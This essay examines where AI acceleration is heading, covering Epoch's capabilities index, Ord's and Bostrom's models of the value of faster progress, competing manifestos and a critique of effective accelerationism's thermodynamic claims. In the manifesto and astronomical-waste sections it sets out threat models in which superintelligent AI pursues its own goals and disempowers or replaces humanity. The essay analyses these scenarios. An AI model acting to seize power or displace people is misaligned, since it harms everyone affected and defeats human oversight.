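# Where AI acceleration is heading and who decides

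## What it means for AI progress to have a direction

Artificial intelligence (AI) is improving quickly, but people disagree about what it is improving toward and whether anyone chose that course. The improvement itself is easier to establish. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest models from the American company Anthropic solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. They also took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results show that AI systems can do more than they could a year ago, but not which abilities will come next, who will use them, or what sort of society will result.

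Several groups influence the direction of AI progress. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, decide what to build and when to release it. Investors pay for the chips and data centres and expect a return. Governments fund research, buy AI systems and make the laws that companies must follow. The public uses the products, votes, and lives with the results.

### Speed, acceleration, direction and destination

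Speed is how fast AI capabilities improve, measured, for instance, by how many points the best test score rises each year. Acceleration is an increase in that speed. The word also refers to the policy of seeking that increase, which the effective accelerationism movement supports. Direction means which capabilities, uses and social outcomes AI progress favours, whether or not anyone intended it. A destination is a state of the world that AI progress leads to, or that someone proposes it should lead to.

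The direction of AI progress, meaning which abilities improve most, is distinct from its speed and its destination. If models in one country improve mostly at finding new drugs, and models in another improve just as fast but mostly at picking faces out of a crowd, progress has the same speed in both countries but a different direction. Progress can also favour some abilities over others for decades without any end state in view, and people who agree on a destination can still disagree about how much it matters to get there soon.

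People in the field most often name superintelligence as the destination, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This is incomplete as a destination because it describes a level of ability but not the society that results. A society in which superintelligent systems have cured most diseases fits the description, and so does one in which a small group uses such systems to rule everyone else. The difference is urgent because of lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become so stable that later people can hardly change them. Societies can usually change course, with some losses, when they dislike where a technology has taken them, but lock-in would mostly remove that option.

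### Three senses of "toward"

When people say a technology is moving toward something, they may mean an observable trend, a goal that some person or group holds, or an outcome that would justify the effort. The history of the car has examples of each occurring without the other two.

As car ownership grew, towns spread out, and shops and jobs moved away from the railway stations. Old maps show this tendency, but no carmaker had set out to produce long commutes, and hardly anyone would give them as the reason for building cars. The flying car was an aim without a tendency. After the Second World War, several American inventors set out to build one, and a few of their machines flew, but traffic stayed on the ground. It is also doubtful that a city full of low-flying commuters would have been worth the trouble. Enabling blind people to travel alone by road was an end without an aim or a tendency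 behind it. It would have been an excellent reason to develop the car further, but for most of the twentieth century carmakers put little or no work into it, and towns laid out for drivers made life harder for people who could not drive.

With AI, each of these senses needs its own kind of evidence. Repeated measurements can reveal a tendency. Companies and governments reveal their aims in what they announce and, more reliably, in what they spend money on. Whether an end would justify the effort is a question about values, which measurement can't settle. A company leader who promises that AI will cure diseases has stated an aim, and probably a good end, but hasn't shown that the technology tends that way. A steep rise in AI's programming ability doesn't show that anyone should want it to rise faster.

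### How researchers measure speed

Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because it can no longer distinguish between the best models once they get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of "general capability". The statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write.

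The method adapts item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, along with a number a for how sharply scores climb as capability rises. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score half, and one whose capability is far higher should get nearly everything right. Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has collected. A model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no benchmarks in common, but Epoch can still place both on one scale because a chain of models with overlapping benchmarks connects them.

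Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 170 is not twice as capable as one at 85. Epoch calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular tests.

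Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models without this feature, the record had risen by only 6 points a year. The move from 6 to 14 is an acceleration. Between September 2024 and the summer of 2026, however, a straight line fits the records well, so much of what people call acceleration in that period was fast progress at a roughly constant speed.

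Claude Fable 5.2 may have changed the trend. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave it a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The trend line for that week was at about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of it. If the old trend still held, a score that high would occur about one time in twenty. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score later that month. Two such scores within weeks are a reason to watch for another acceleration, but they are too few to establish one.

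### What a single number leaves out

Merging 41 tests into one score hides the differences between them, and those differences would show the direction of progress. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. (Epoch updates its estimates as results come in, and by November Astra's overall score was 169.) Anyone who saw only the overall scores would have concluded that OpenAI was slightly ahead and missed that the two companies were strong at different things.

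Gains within one company's models are uneven too. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* sets the new model beside Fable 5.1:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Paid freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam, with tools) | 65.6% | 74.2% |

Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, since the last few questions on an exam may be much harder than the first. Still, a model that more than doubles its score in robotics and freelance work has changed in a way that readers can't see from one overall score. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats Ethan Mollick's term for the result, "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that is about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and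 "jagged" means that it is well above them at some tasks and below them at others.

Someone also has to choose the tests. Epoch says it plans to let users pick their own benchmarks in case they disagree with its selection. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain their choice in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and the use of AI to improve AI. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they think anyone tracking the best models should look where those models will matter most. That is sensible for their purpose, but GDPx scores could rise for years without showing whether AI had become better at running a housing office.

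A high benchmark score does not guarantee that a model can do real work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Direction, as defined above, also includes uses and social outcomes, and no benchmark in the index was designed to measure who benefits from a model or who loses a job because of it.

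The index gives one clue about who sets the pace. Of the thirteen models that set new records on Epoch's reasoning trend between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

### "Progress" and "acceleration"

In his May 2025 essay "The Fragility of Naive Dynamism", published in his newsletter *Exploring Cooperation*, David Manheim objected that public argument about technology often treats going faster as the same thing as getting somewhere better. He argues that the word "progress" covers both building more of what people already understand, such as houses, ports and power stations, and advancing technologies, above all AI, that change the rules everyone else lives by.

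He separates them with an argument from game theory. People who deal with each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate if the rules stay the same long enough for cooperation to benefit them. More housing changes the payoffs predictably, but a technology that changes many things at once can leave people unsure which game they are in. The institutions that made earlier progress beneficial also developed when change was slower. On this view, someone can consistently want faster building and slower AI, and being for or against acceleration in general makes little sense.

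It is hard to tell the two activities apart in advance. One of Manheim's examples is the car, which he thinks helped bring about the sexual revolution by letting young couples get away from watchful neighbours. Its first buyers must have seen it as just an improvement on the horse. Manheim grants that the difference is one of degree, which makes it hard to use as a rule for deciding what to speed up.

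Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, worry about another effect of talking mainly about pace. If people believe that the pace is fixed in advance, they stop asking whether anyone wants it, and politics becomes a performance. The two writers ask instead what kind of world AI is helping to build and whom it will serve. Their answer, that AI as now developed is an "ideological project", rests more on argument than on data. They cite one figure, from the 2025 AI Index: Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and their direct affiliates trained over 70 percent of the models that used the most computing power. Epoch's list of record-setters has different names, partly because it is based on test scores rather than computing power, but both lists are very short.

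### Three manifestos, three futures

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) shows how far apart the proposed destinations are by comparing one founding text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear that AI could end humanity. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study the harm that AI does now. The paper compares the texts' pictures of the future, their values, their views of science, and how much room they leave for human choice.

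| | Where AI leads by default | The future they want | Who should steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligent systems pursue their own goals and disempower or kill humanity | Human survival first, other benefits after that | Governments acting together, with a global "off switch" |
| Andreessen | Markets and technology feed each other and bring abundance, unless regulators obstruct them | Growth without limit, perhaps beyond Earth | Entrepreneurs and markets |
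| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality and the power of those who already hold it | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it | Those communities, working with researchers |

The camps also differ over how tendency, aim and justifying end fit together. MIRI sees the tendency as the danger, because it thinks AI development is heading toward extinction even though nobody is aiming at it. Andreessen sees hardly any gap between the three, since he thinks markets tend toward growth, entrepreneurs aim at it, and "everything good is downstream of growth". DAIR rejects the idea of a single destination and wants research to start from what communities need. All three could accept Epoch's trend line as accurate and still disagree about what it means. MIRI would take another 14 points to mean less time to prevent a catastrophe, Andreessen would expect more abundance, and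 DAIR would probably ask who had picked the tests.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each camp treats the course of AI as fixed unless the world adopts that camp's own remedy. They think this narrows the choices that policymakers consider, and they would rather judge rules by their practical effects. Their evidence is thin, with only one text per camp, and they call it a snapshot themselves. The charge of determinism also seems too strong. MIRI's warning is conditional, like a doctor telling a patient that he will die without an operation, and that isn't fatalism. Andreessen and DAIR explicitly reject technological determinism and inevitability, respectively, so Oldenburg and Papyshev had to infer the assumption from the rest of each text. Their narrower point holds up better. Each manifesto presents one default future and one way to avoid it, with little indication that there might be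 other possibilities.

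## Why arriving sooner is different from arriving somewhere better

Getting to the future sooner isn't necessarily good, even if the future will be better than the present. The philosopher Toby Ord reaches this conclusion in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, where he uses a simple mathematical model to test a common argument for faster AI progress. The argument is that technology has mostly made life better, so people should want the next advances as soon as possible. Ord finds that this argument can fail, and that reaching the same future a year early can even do harm, depending on how humanity comes to an end.

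### The future as an area under a curve

Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at time t, written v(t), is how well things are going at that moment. For a classical utilitarian, that would be the happiness of everyone alive minus their suffering, but the height can also include knowledge, art or the state of nature. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end at time τ:

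V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

The height now is v0, the height at the end is vτ, and the average height in between is v̄.

Ord calls it an advancement when the whole curve moves earlier by a small amount of time, δt. If δt is one year, humanity reaches every later stage a year sooner. To find what that is worth, we can split the future into three pieces. A is the coming year, B is everything from then until the end, and C is the extra year humanity would have had if the end had come a year later. Humanity gets A + B without the advancement, but with it humanity skips A, and whether it gains C in return depends on what causes the end.

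Suppose something outside human control fixes the end date, such as the sun burning out. Humanity then gets B + C, because it arrives at the final level a year early and has an extra year there. The change in value is C − A, or approximately

(vτ − v0)δt

Now suppose that progress itself causes the end, for instance through a weapon that destroys any civilisation soon after its discovery. Moving progress forward by a year moves the discovery forward too. Humanity gets only B, and the change is −A, or approximately

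−v0δt

Ord's shorter essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), compares this to listening to an album that gets better as it goes. Someone who skips a good early track hears the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song overall. The same reasoning applies to disasters short of extinction, such as a permanent world dictatorship, if faster progress would bring them on earlier.

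Both formulas treat the height of the curve as nearly constant over δt. If value changes by less than 5% a year, the estimates of A and C are accurate to within 5% for an advancement of up to a year. Neither formula contains τ, so a one-year head start is worth no more to a civilisation that lasts a billion years than to one that lasts a million, unless the longer-lived one also reaches a higher level of value.

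### Speed-ups and permanent gains

An advancement puts humanity ahead once. A speed-up keeps making the lead longer. If γ is the factor by which progress speeds up, then γ = 1.01 means that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101. With a fixed end date, humanity passes through its old history in τ/γ years and spends the time left over at roughly the final level, so the speed-up is worth about

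(vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ

If the end also comes earlier, humanity passes through all the same levels but spends less time at each. The value of the future then changes by −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ, which is a loss whenever the future as a whole is worth having.

A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount δv at every moment without changing the timing. It is worth δv·τ, regardless of how the end comes about.

Suppose value per year rises in a straight line from v0 = 1 to vτ = 10 over τ = 1,000 years. The average is then 5.5 per year, so the whole future is worth 5,500.

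| Change | End date fixed from outside | Progress brings the end forward |
|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement | +9 | −1 |
| Permanent 1% speed-up | about +45 | about −54 |
| Permanent gain of 0.01 | +10 | +10 |

A gain of 0.01 is only 1% of today's value, but over a thousand years it adds up to 10, which is more than the 9 gained from a year's head start. If humanity lasted a million years, the same gain would be worth 10,000, and the head start would still be worth 9.

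However, Ord points out that most discoveries don't produce permanent gains, because someone else would have made them later. If a rival would have produced the same improvement after 50 years, the 0.01 is worth 0.5 in total rather than 10. Saving something irreplaceable is more likely to produce a permanent gain, as is improving the values that guide society before they become locked in. Speed-ups may not be permanent either, for a similar reason. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so a people who had started it early would probably have given humanity a head start rather than a permanent increase in speed.

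### When a head start is a good bet

Nobody knows which kind of end humanity faces. Let p be the probability that the end date is fixed from outside. The expected value of an advancement is then

p(vτ − v0)δt − (1 − p)v0δt = (p·vτ − v0)δt

An advancement has positive expected value when p is greater than v0/vτ, which is 10% in the example. At even odds, a one-year head start is worth +4. Someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself could still favour an advancement, because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss.

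The same calculation for a permanent speed-up gives a threshold of v̄/vτ, or 55%. This threshold is higher because a speed-up that ends in self-destruction shortens every later stage, including the best ones, whereas an advancement removes only a year at today's level. So an argument for one burst of faster progress doesn't automatically support a permanently higher rate.

The 10% figure depends on the assumptions that the curve has the same shape whichever way the end comes, that the advancement changes neither the probability p nor the chance of a disaster along the way, and that the advancement lasts until the very end. It also depends on how good the final years are. If vτ were 2 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%.

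Even if an advancement is a good bet, the effort might do more good elsewhere. Ord compares advancements with reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Raising the chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80. In the example, that is worth about 69, compared with 9 for a year's head start in the favourable case. In a million-year future with a long, high plateau, a one-year advancement matters about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in near-term survival, and Ord thinks the latter would be much easier to achieve.

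### Where the assumptions could fail

Ord's model works only if value can be assigned to particular times and added up. Many ethical views meet that condition, but judging the future by the average welfare of everyone who will ever live does not. On that view, skipping a year at level 1 could count as an improvement, because that year lowers the average. Skipping the year would also be an improvement if the present is worse than nothing, as it would be for someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human life today.

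Discounting makes a bigger difference. Economists usually give less weight to benefits the later they come. Ord accepts this for money, which tends to be worth less to richer people in the future. But the height of his curve already measures value, and he sees no good reason to count people's welfare for less just because they live later. If a planner discounts value in the example at 3% a year, a one-year advancement is worth about +0.3 however humanity ends, since events a thousand years away have almost no weight. Ord describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The loss of 1 becomes a small gain only because the planner hardly cares about the people who lose the final year.

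A high discount rate doesn't always favour speed, though. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models extinction risk that builds up as AI makes the economy grow, calls impatience a "double-edged sword". Impatience reduces the weight of both a future extinction and the future growth that would justify the risk.

An advancement also moves science, institutions and moral norms forward together, which no real policy does. Faster AI moves some parts of society ahead and leaves others where they were, which might be better or worse than a uniform shift. Ord thinks efforts to advance progress could rival risk reduction only through such uneven effects. For example, they could speed up defensive technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones.

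The most serious challenge is to the assumption that progress brings every danger forward unchanged. Some dangers build up for as long as society stays in a particular condition, such as having nuclear weapons without a reliable way to prevent a war, so passing through that condition faster reduces exposure. In the example, if the skipped year carries a probability h of ending everything, skipping it is worth about 5,500h − 1, even if progress also brings the eventual end forward. The advancement is therefore worthwhile if the risk during that year exceeds about one in 5,500, which is much lower than many people's estimates for the coming year.

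In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that once any risky technology exists, standing still is dangerous too. Growth speeds up technical solutions and makes society rich enough to spend more on safety, so the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) allowed two main exceptions: extreme policy failures and cases in which acceleration itself adds to the danger.

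Acceleration helps less when the danger comes from taking a step, such as running a new kind of experiment for the first time. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the 2025 paper's claim that merely doing risky experiments earlier leaves their total risk unchanged. If doing many at once is disproportionately dangerous, going faster increases the risk.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to a frontier AI company. Slowing down keeps a dangerous model in use for more months and does not by itself reduce the danger of building a stronger one. It helps if the company spends the extra time on safety research. Gan's scenario takes its 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, the risk falls to 8% if the company starts its normal research programme late and puts the spare computing power into safety,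 but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 8% assumes that safety research is at least moderately productive, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

There is no good estimate of how often faster science leads to disaster. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a 6.25% chance that three things are all true of the dangers from new biology: experts are right about their scale (25%), science can still affect when they begin (50%), and faster science can't also bring safety sooner (50%). The paper concludes that governments should mostly treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals. However, two of the three numbers are 50% guesses, and 6.25% is a large probability if the result could be extinction.

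### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument for putting safety before speed begins as an argument for speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses over ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If those people were computer-simulated rather than biological, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

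Bostrom then compares the loss from delaying space settlement with the loss from never achieving it. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. One percentage point of a billion-year future is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one point would justify a delay of at least that long. He sums this up for utilitarians as "Minimize existential risk!".

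Some defenders of faster AI reject using this argument against acceleration. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, nobody might be left to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that destroyed humanity could go on to build their own civilisation. On this view, the loss from an AI takeover would be the deaths of the eight billion people alive today. That would be a terrible disaster, but people could weigh it against the lives that faster medical progress would save. These critics also doubt that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, since experts struggle to predict the effects of housing policy over twenty years.

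The objection about replacement works only if the AI civilisation would be nearly as valuable as the human one. If it would be 10% less valuable, perhaps because many of its members lacked conscious experience, then in Bostrom's calculation an AI takeover would be as bad as a 10% risk of losing everything. The doubt about prediction is harder to answer. A delay that postpones the same outcome gains almost nothing in the long run, so anyone who defends delay for its long-run benefits has to explain how it would permanently improve humanity's chances.

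### The case for speed from people alive now

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considers people who care only about those who exist now or will exist regardless of what anyone does. For them, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and a galactic population that is never born doesn't count. If advanced technology could keep people alive long enough to enjoy its benefits, this view gives a strong reason to hurry, because everyone who dies before the technology arrives misses out.

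In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

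(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result shows how much an enormous prize can outweigh in an average. It compares launching today with never launching, so it leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

Bostrom's next model includes that option. Let m0 be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk from launching starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. The launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years is

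t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait depends on the pace of safety research in a surprising way. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, people should launch at once, because they would die waiting for a small improvement. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should wait about nine years, and by then the remaining risk is still around 19%. At 50% a year, the wait is about four years and the remaining risk about 3%.

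Discounting the future favours a longer wait before launch if superintelligence only makes lives longer, but it can favour a shorter wait if life afterwards would be much better. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to spare, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest soon after capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. His rough advice is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into military programmes or become a permanent ban.

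Even on a view that ignores future generations, the case for speed depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. A one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points would save 800 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, far more than the 62 million who die in a year. A ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point would save 80 million in expectation, but about 620 million people would die during the delay.

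In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper ignores future generations and misjudges what living people want. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life, though he cites no survey. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation doesn't resolve this objection, because a higher average life expectancy doesn't give anyone the right to risk other people's lives. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he had planned to cover the existential-risk perspective too, but that this work "might never get done".

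### Care over speed without extinction

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, argued in 2024 that care could matter more than speed even if AI posed no risk of extinction, because today's systems shape the ones that come after them. She expects events would unfold quite differently if the first AI to match humans were a software copy of a human brain than if it resembled OpenAI's GPT models. She compares the present to a plateau from which humanity could climb very different hills. People who push for maximum speed are choosing the first hill they find a path to, which may not be the highest.

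In Ord's terms, Grace is concerned with which curve humanity follows. Suppose a year of extra care could put humanity on a curve that rises from 1 to 11 over the thousand years, instead of from 1 to 10. The better curve is worth 500 more, and a year's delay loses about 9 if the end date is fixed, so the care is worthwhile if it has more than about a 2% chance of working. Grace's argument depends on early differences between AI systems lasting, but she offers no evidence that they would. If the two curves merged again after 50 years, the better one would be worth only 1.25 more, and the year's delay would lose more than it gained.

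## Whether acceleration has a purpose built into it

Ord, Bostrom and Grace disagree about speed, but all three judge acceleration by the future it would bring. Other writers look for its purpose in the process itself. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks the process serves nothing beyond its own growth. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement that wants technology to grow as fast as possible, starts from a similar view, but its founder thinks the growth is good and that physics supports him.

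### Land's runaway loop

Land's argument depends on the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm so that the temperature stays near the level someone chose. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes modern history as a positive feedback loop between commerce and industry. Sales pay for better machines, the machines make more things to sell, and nobody has to intend the overall result. Land calls humanity the loop's "temporary host, not its master", and says of the loop that "its only purpose is itself".

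Land adds that the loop leaves people less and less time to decide, so a public debate about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". He takes the slogan "accelerate the process" from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who asked in 1972 whether the way past capitalism might be more of it. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to develop a left-wing version that would keep the technology and drop the capitalism. Land dismisses the attempt because he uses "capital" to mean anything that reliably feeds acceleration. That makes his claim impossible to refute, because if a socialist state accelerated computing, he could call the programme capital.

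The loop is real, since chip makers do use revenue from current chips to design new ones. But positive feedback doesn't guarantee endless growth. A forest fire also feeds itself, and it stops when the wood runs out. Nor does the lack of an overall goal make a process its own goal, since it may have no goal at all. Land describes a tendency that nobody aims at and that no end justifies, which gives people no reason to help it along.

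### The e/acc argument, step by step

The founder of e/acc does think people should help. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who runs the chip company Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his claim that e/acc is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

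The movement's founding text appeared in 2022. Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is an example. Living things take in free energy and give off heat, and their copies take in still more, so nature favours whatever replicates well.
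3. Intelligence continues the process on a shorter timescale, because an animal that notices patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms, and markets move resources to the ones that civilisation finds useful. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
5. Such a system adapts faster when it contains more variety, which central control tends to suppress.
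6. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the growth of civilisation.

Free energy is energy that can do work. A charged battery and a bucket of lukewarm water may hold the same amount of energy, but only the battery can run a phone. Using the phone dissipates the battery's energy, or turns it into spread-out heat that is hard to use again. Entropy measures how far this spreading has gone.

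To measure success, Verdon uses the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for ranking civilisations by their energy use. A Type I civilisation uses power on the scale of what its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses a galaxy's. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous formula, where P is power in watts:

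K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a score of 0.73. Reaching 0.83 would take ten times as much power.

The score measures how much power a civilisation uses but not what for, so a megawatt counts the same in a hospital and in a prison camp. In a July 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Verdon narrowed the measure to energy that goes into sustaining and growing civilisation. Someone then has to decide which uses count as growth, and physics doesn't determine that. Verdon's own work raises another difficulty. He left quantum computing to build chips that run AI on far less energy, but a chip that halves the energy per calculation raises humanity's score only if people then run more than twice as many calculations.

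### What England's physics covers

England's theory starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

P(backwards) / P(forwards) = e^(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the forward process releases into its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Suppose a billiard ball rolls to a stop and loses one joule of energy to the table as heat. For the ball to start rolling again by itself, the atoms of the cloth would all have to push it at once. The odds against that at room temperature are about 1 followed by 10²⁰ zeros.

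England extended the relation to compare two states that a system might end up in. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that finds no error in his derivation, goes through the four terms of the result. Other things being equal, the likelier state is the one that

- is closer to thermal equilibrium, the condition in which everything has settled to the same temperature
- could more easily turn back into the starting state
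- dissipates more work, on average, on the way there
- dissipates a more consistent amount from one possible path to another.

The e/acc argument uses only the term for average dissipation. The other terms can outweigh it, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a living planet.

The essay tests the idea on a tree sealed off from everything except light and heat. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and eventually burns the sugar, so the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would heat the soil directly. Dissipation therefore gives the tree no clear advantage over bare ground, and in the long run the sealed-in tree dies and rots. A defender of e/acc could answer that forests absorb more light than pale sand does. But fresh asphalt absorbs more than a forest, so if dissipation were all that counted, a car park would be favoured over a forest.

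Similarly, the Earth as a whole radiates the energy it gets from sunlight back into space as heat, whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury is lifeless and much smaller than the Earth, but it dissipates roughly as much solar energy because it is closer to the sun. England's theory also requires a source of energy outside the system, and no such source is known for the universe, so his result doesn't support claims about what "the universe" prefers.

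Intelligence can increase dissipation. Humans have split uranium atoms that would otherwise have stayed whole for far longer, and a swarm of solar collectors around the sun would capture light otherwise headed into space and turn it into heat. But England's equation has no term for intelligence, and plenty of things dissipate energy without it, including a kettle, which uses about a hundred times as much power as a human brain.

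The laws of thermodynamics also do little to determine the speed of change. The second law gives the direction, since the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall, but it doesn't give the rate. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, yet diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Crooks's relation gives the ratio between two probabilities without giving either one. In 2013, England derived a limit on how much faster a self-copying system can multiply than decay, given the heat it releases, but this limit doesn't predict the actual rate. None of these equations determines whether Epoch's capabilities index should rise by 6 points a year or by 14.

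### From a tendency to a reason

Even if nature did favour civilisations that are smarter and use more energy, people would still need a reason to help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a statement about what ought to happen doesn't follow from statements about what does happen. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* gives the example of infant death, which was common in nature until people fought it. A reader commenting on Jezos's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

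The e/acc position also has trouble with its claim that acceleration is inevitable. If acceleration were as inevitable as gravity, it wouldn't need a movement, and if it does need one, people have a choice and can ask for reasons to support it.

On Manifold, Verdon said nobody can stop progress in the long run, but people can avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way. The position is consistent, but it brings in a value he had rejected earlier in the interview, when he said suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics. He also said he would "rather die" than live under a world government that controlled AI. Someone who cared only about persistence and energy would want to know how long that government would last and how much energy it would use before deciding.

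Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" gives a more practical reason. He argues that people who build useful technology gain money and status, so their genes and ideas spread, while those who hold back fade out. Hsu joked that anyone who disagreed could join the Amish. But the Amish, who limit their use of technology, have roughly doubled in number every twenty years, a rate few technologically ambitious societies approach. Because they depend on a technologically advanced country for their defence, their growth doesn't disprove the argument for whole nations, but it does show that a group can succeed in evolutionary terms without adopting technology quickly. The slogan also gives people a reason to avoid losing, but no reason to think that the winners' future is good.

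Verdon replies to utilitarians that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism will survive, so it would be better to measure survival directly. The idea that pain is a survival signal may well explain how it evolved, but not why most people want an anaesthetic at the dentist even though it doesn't improve their chances of survival.

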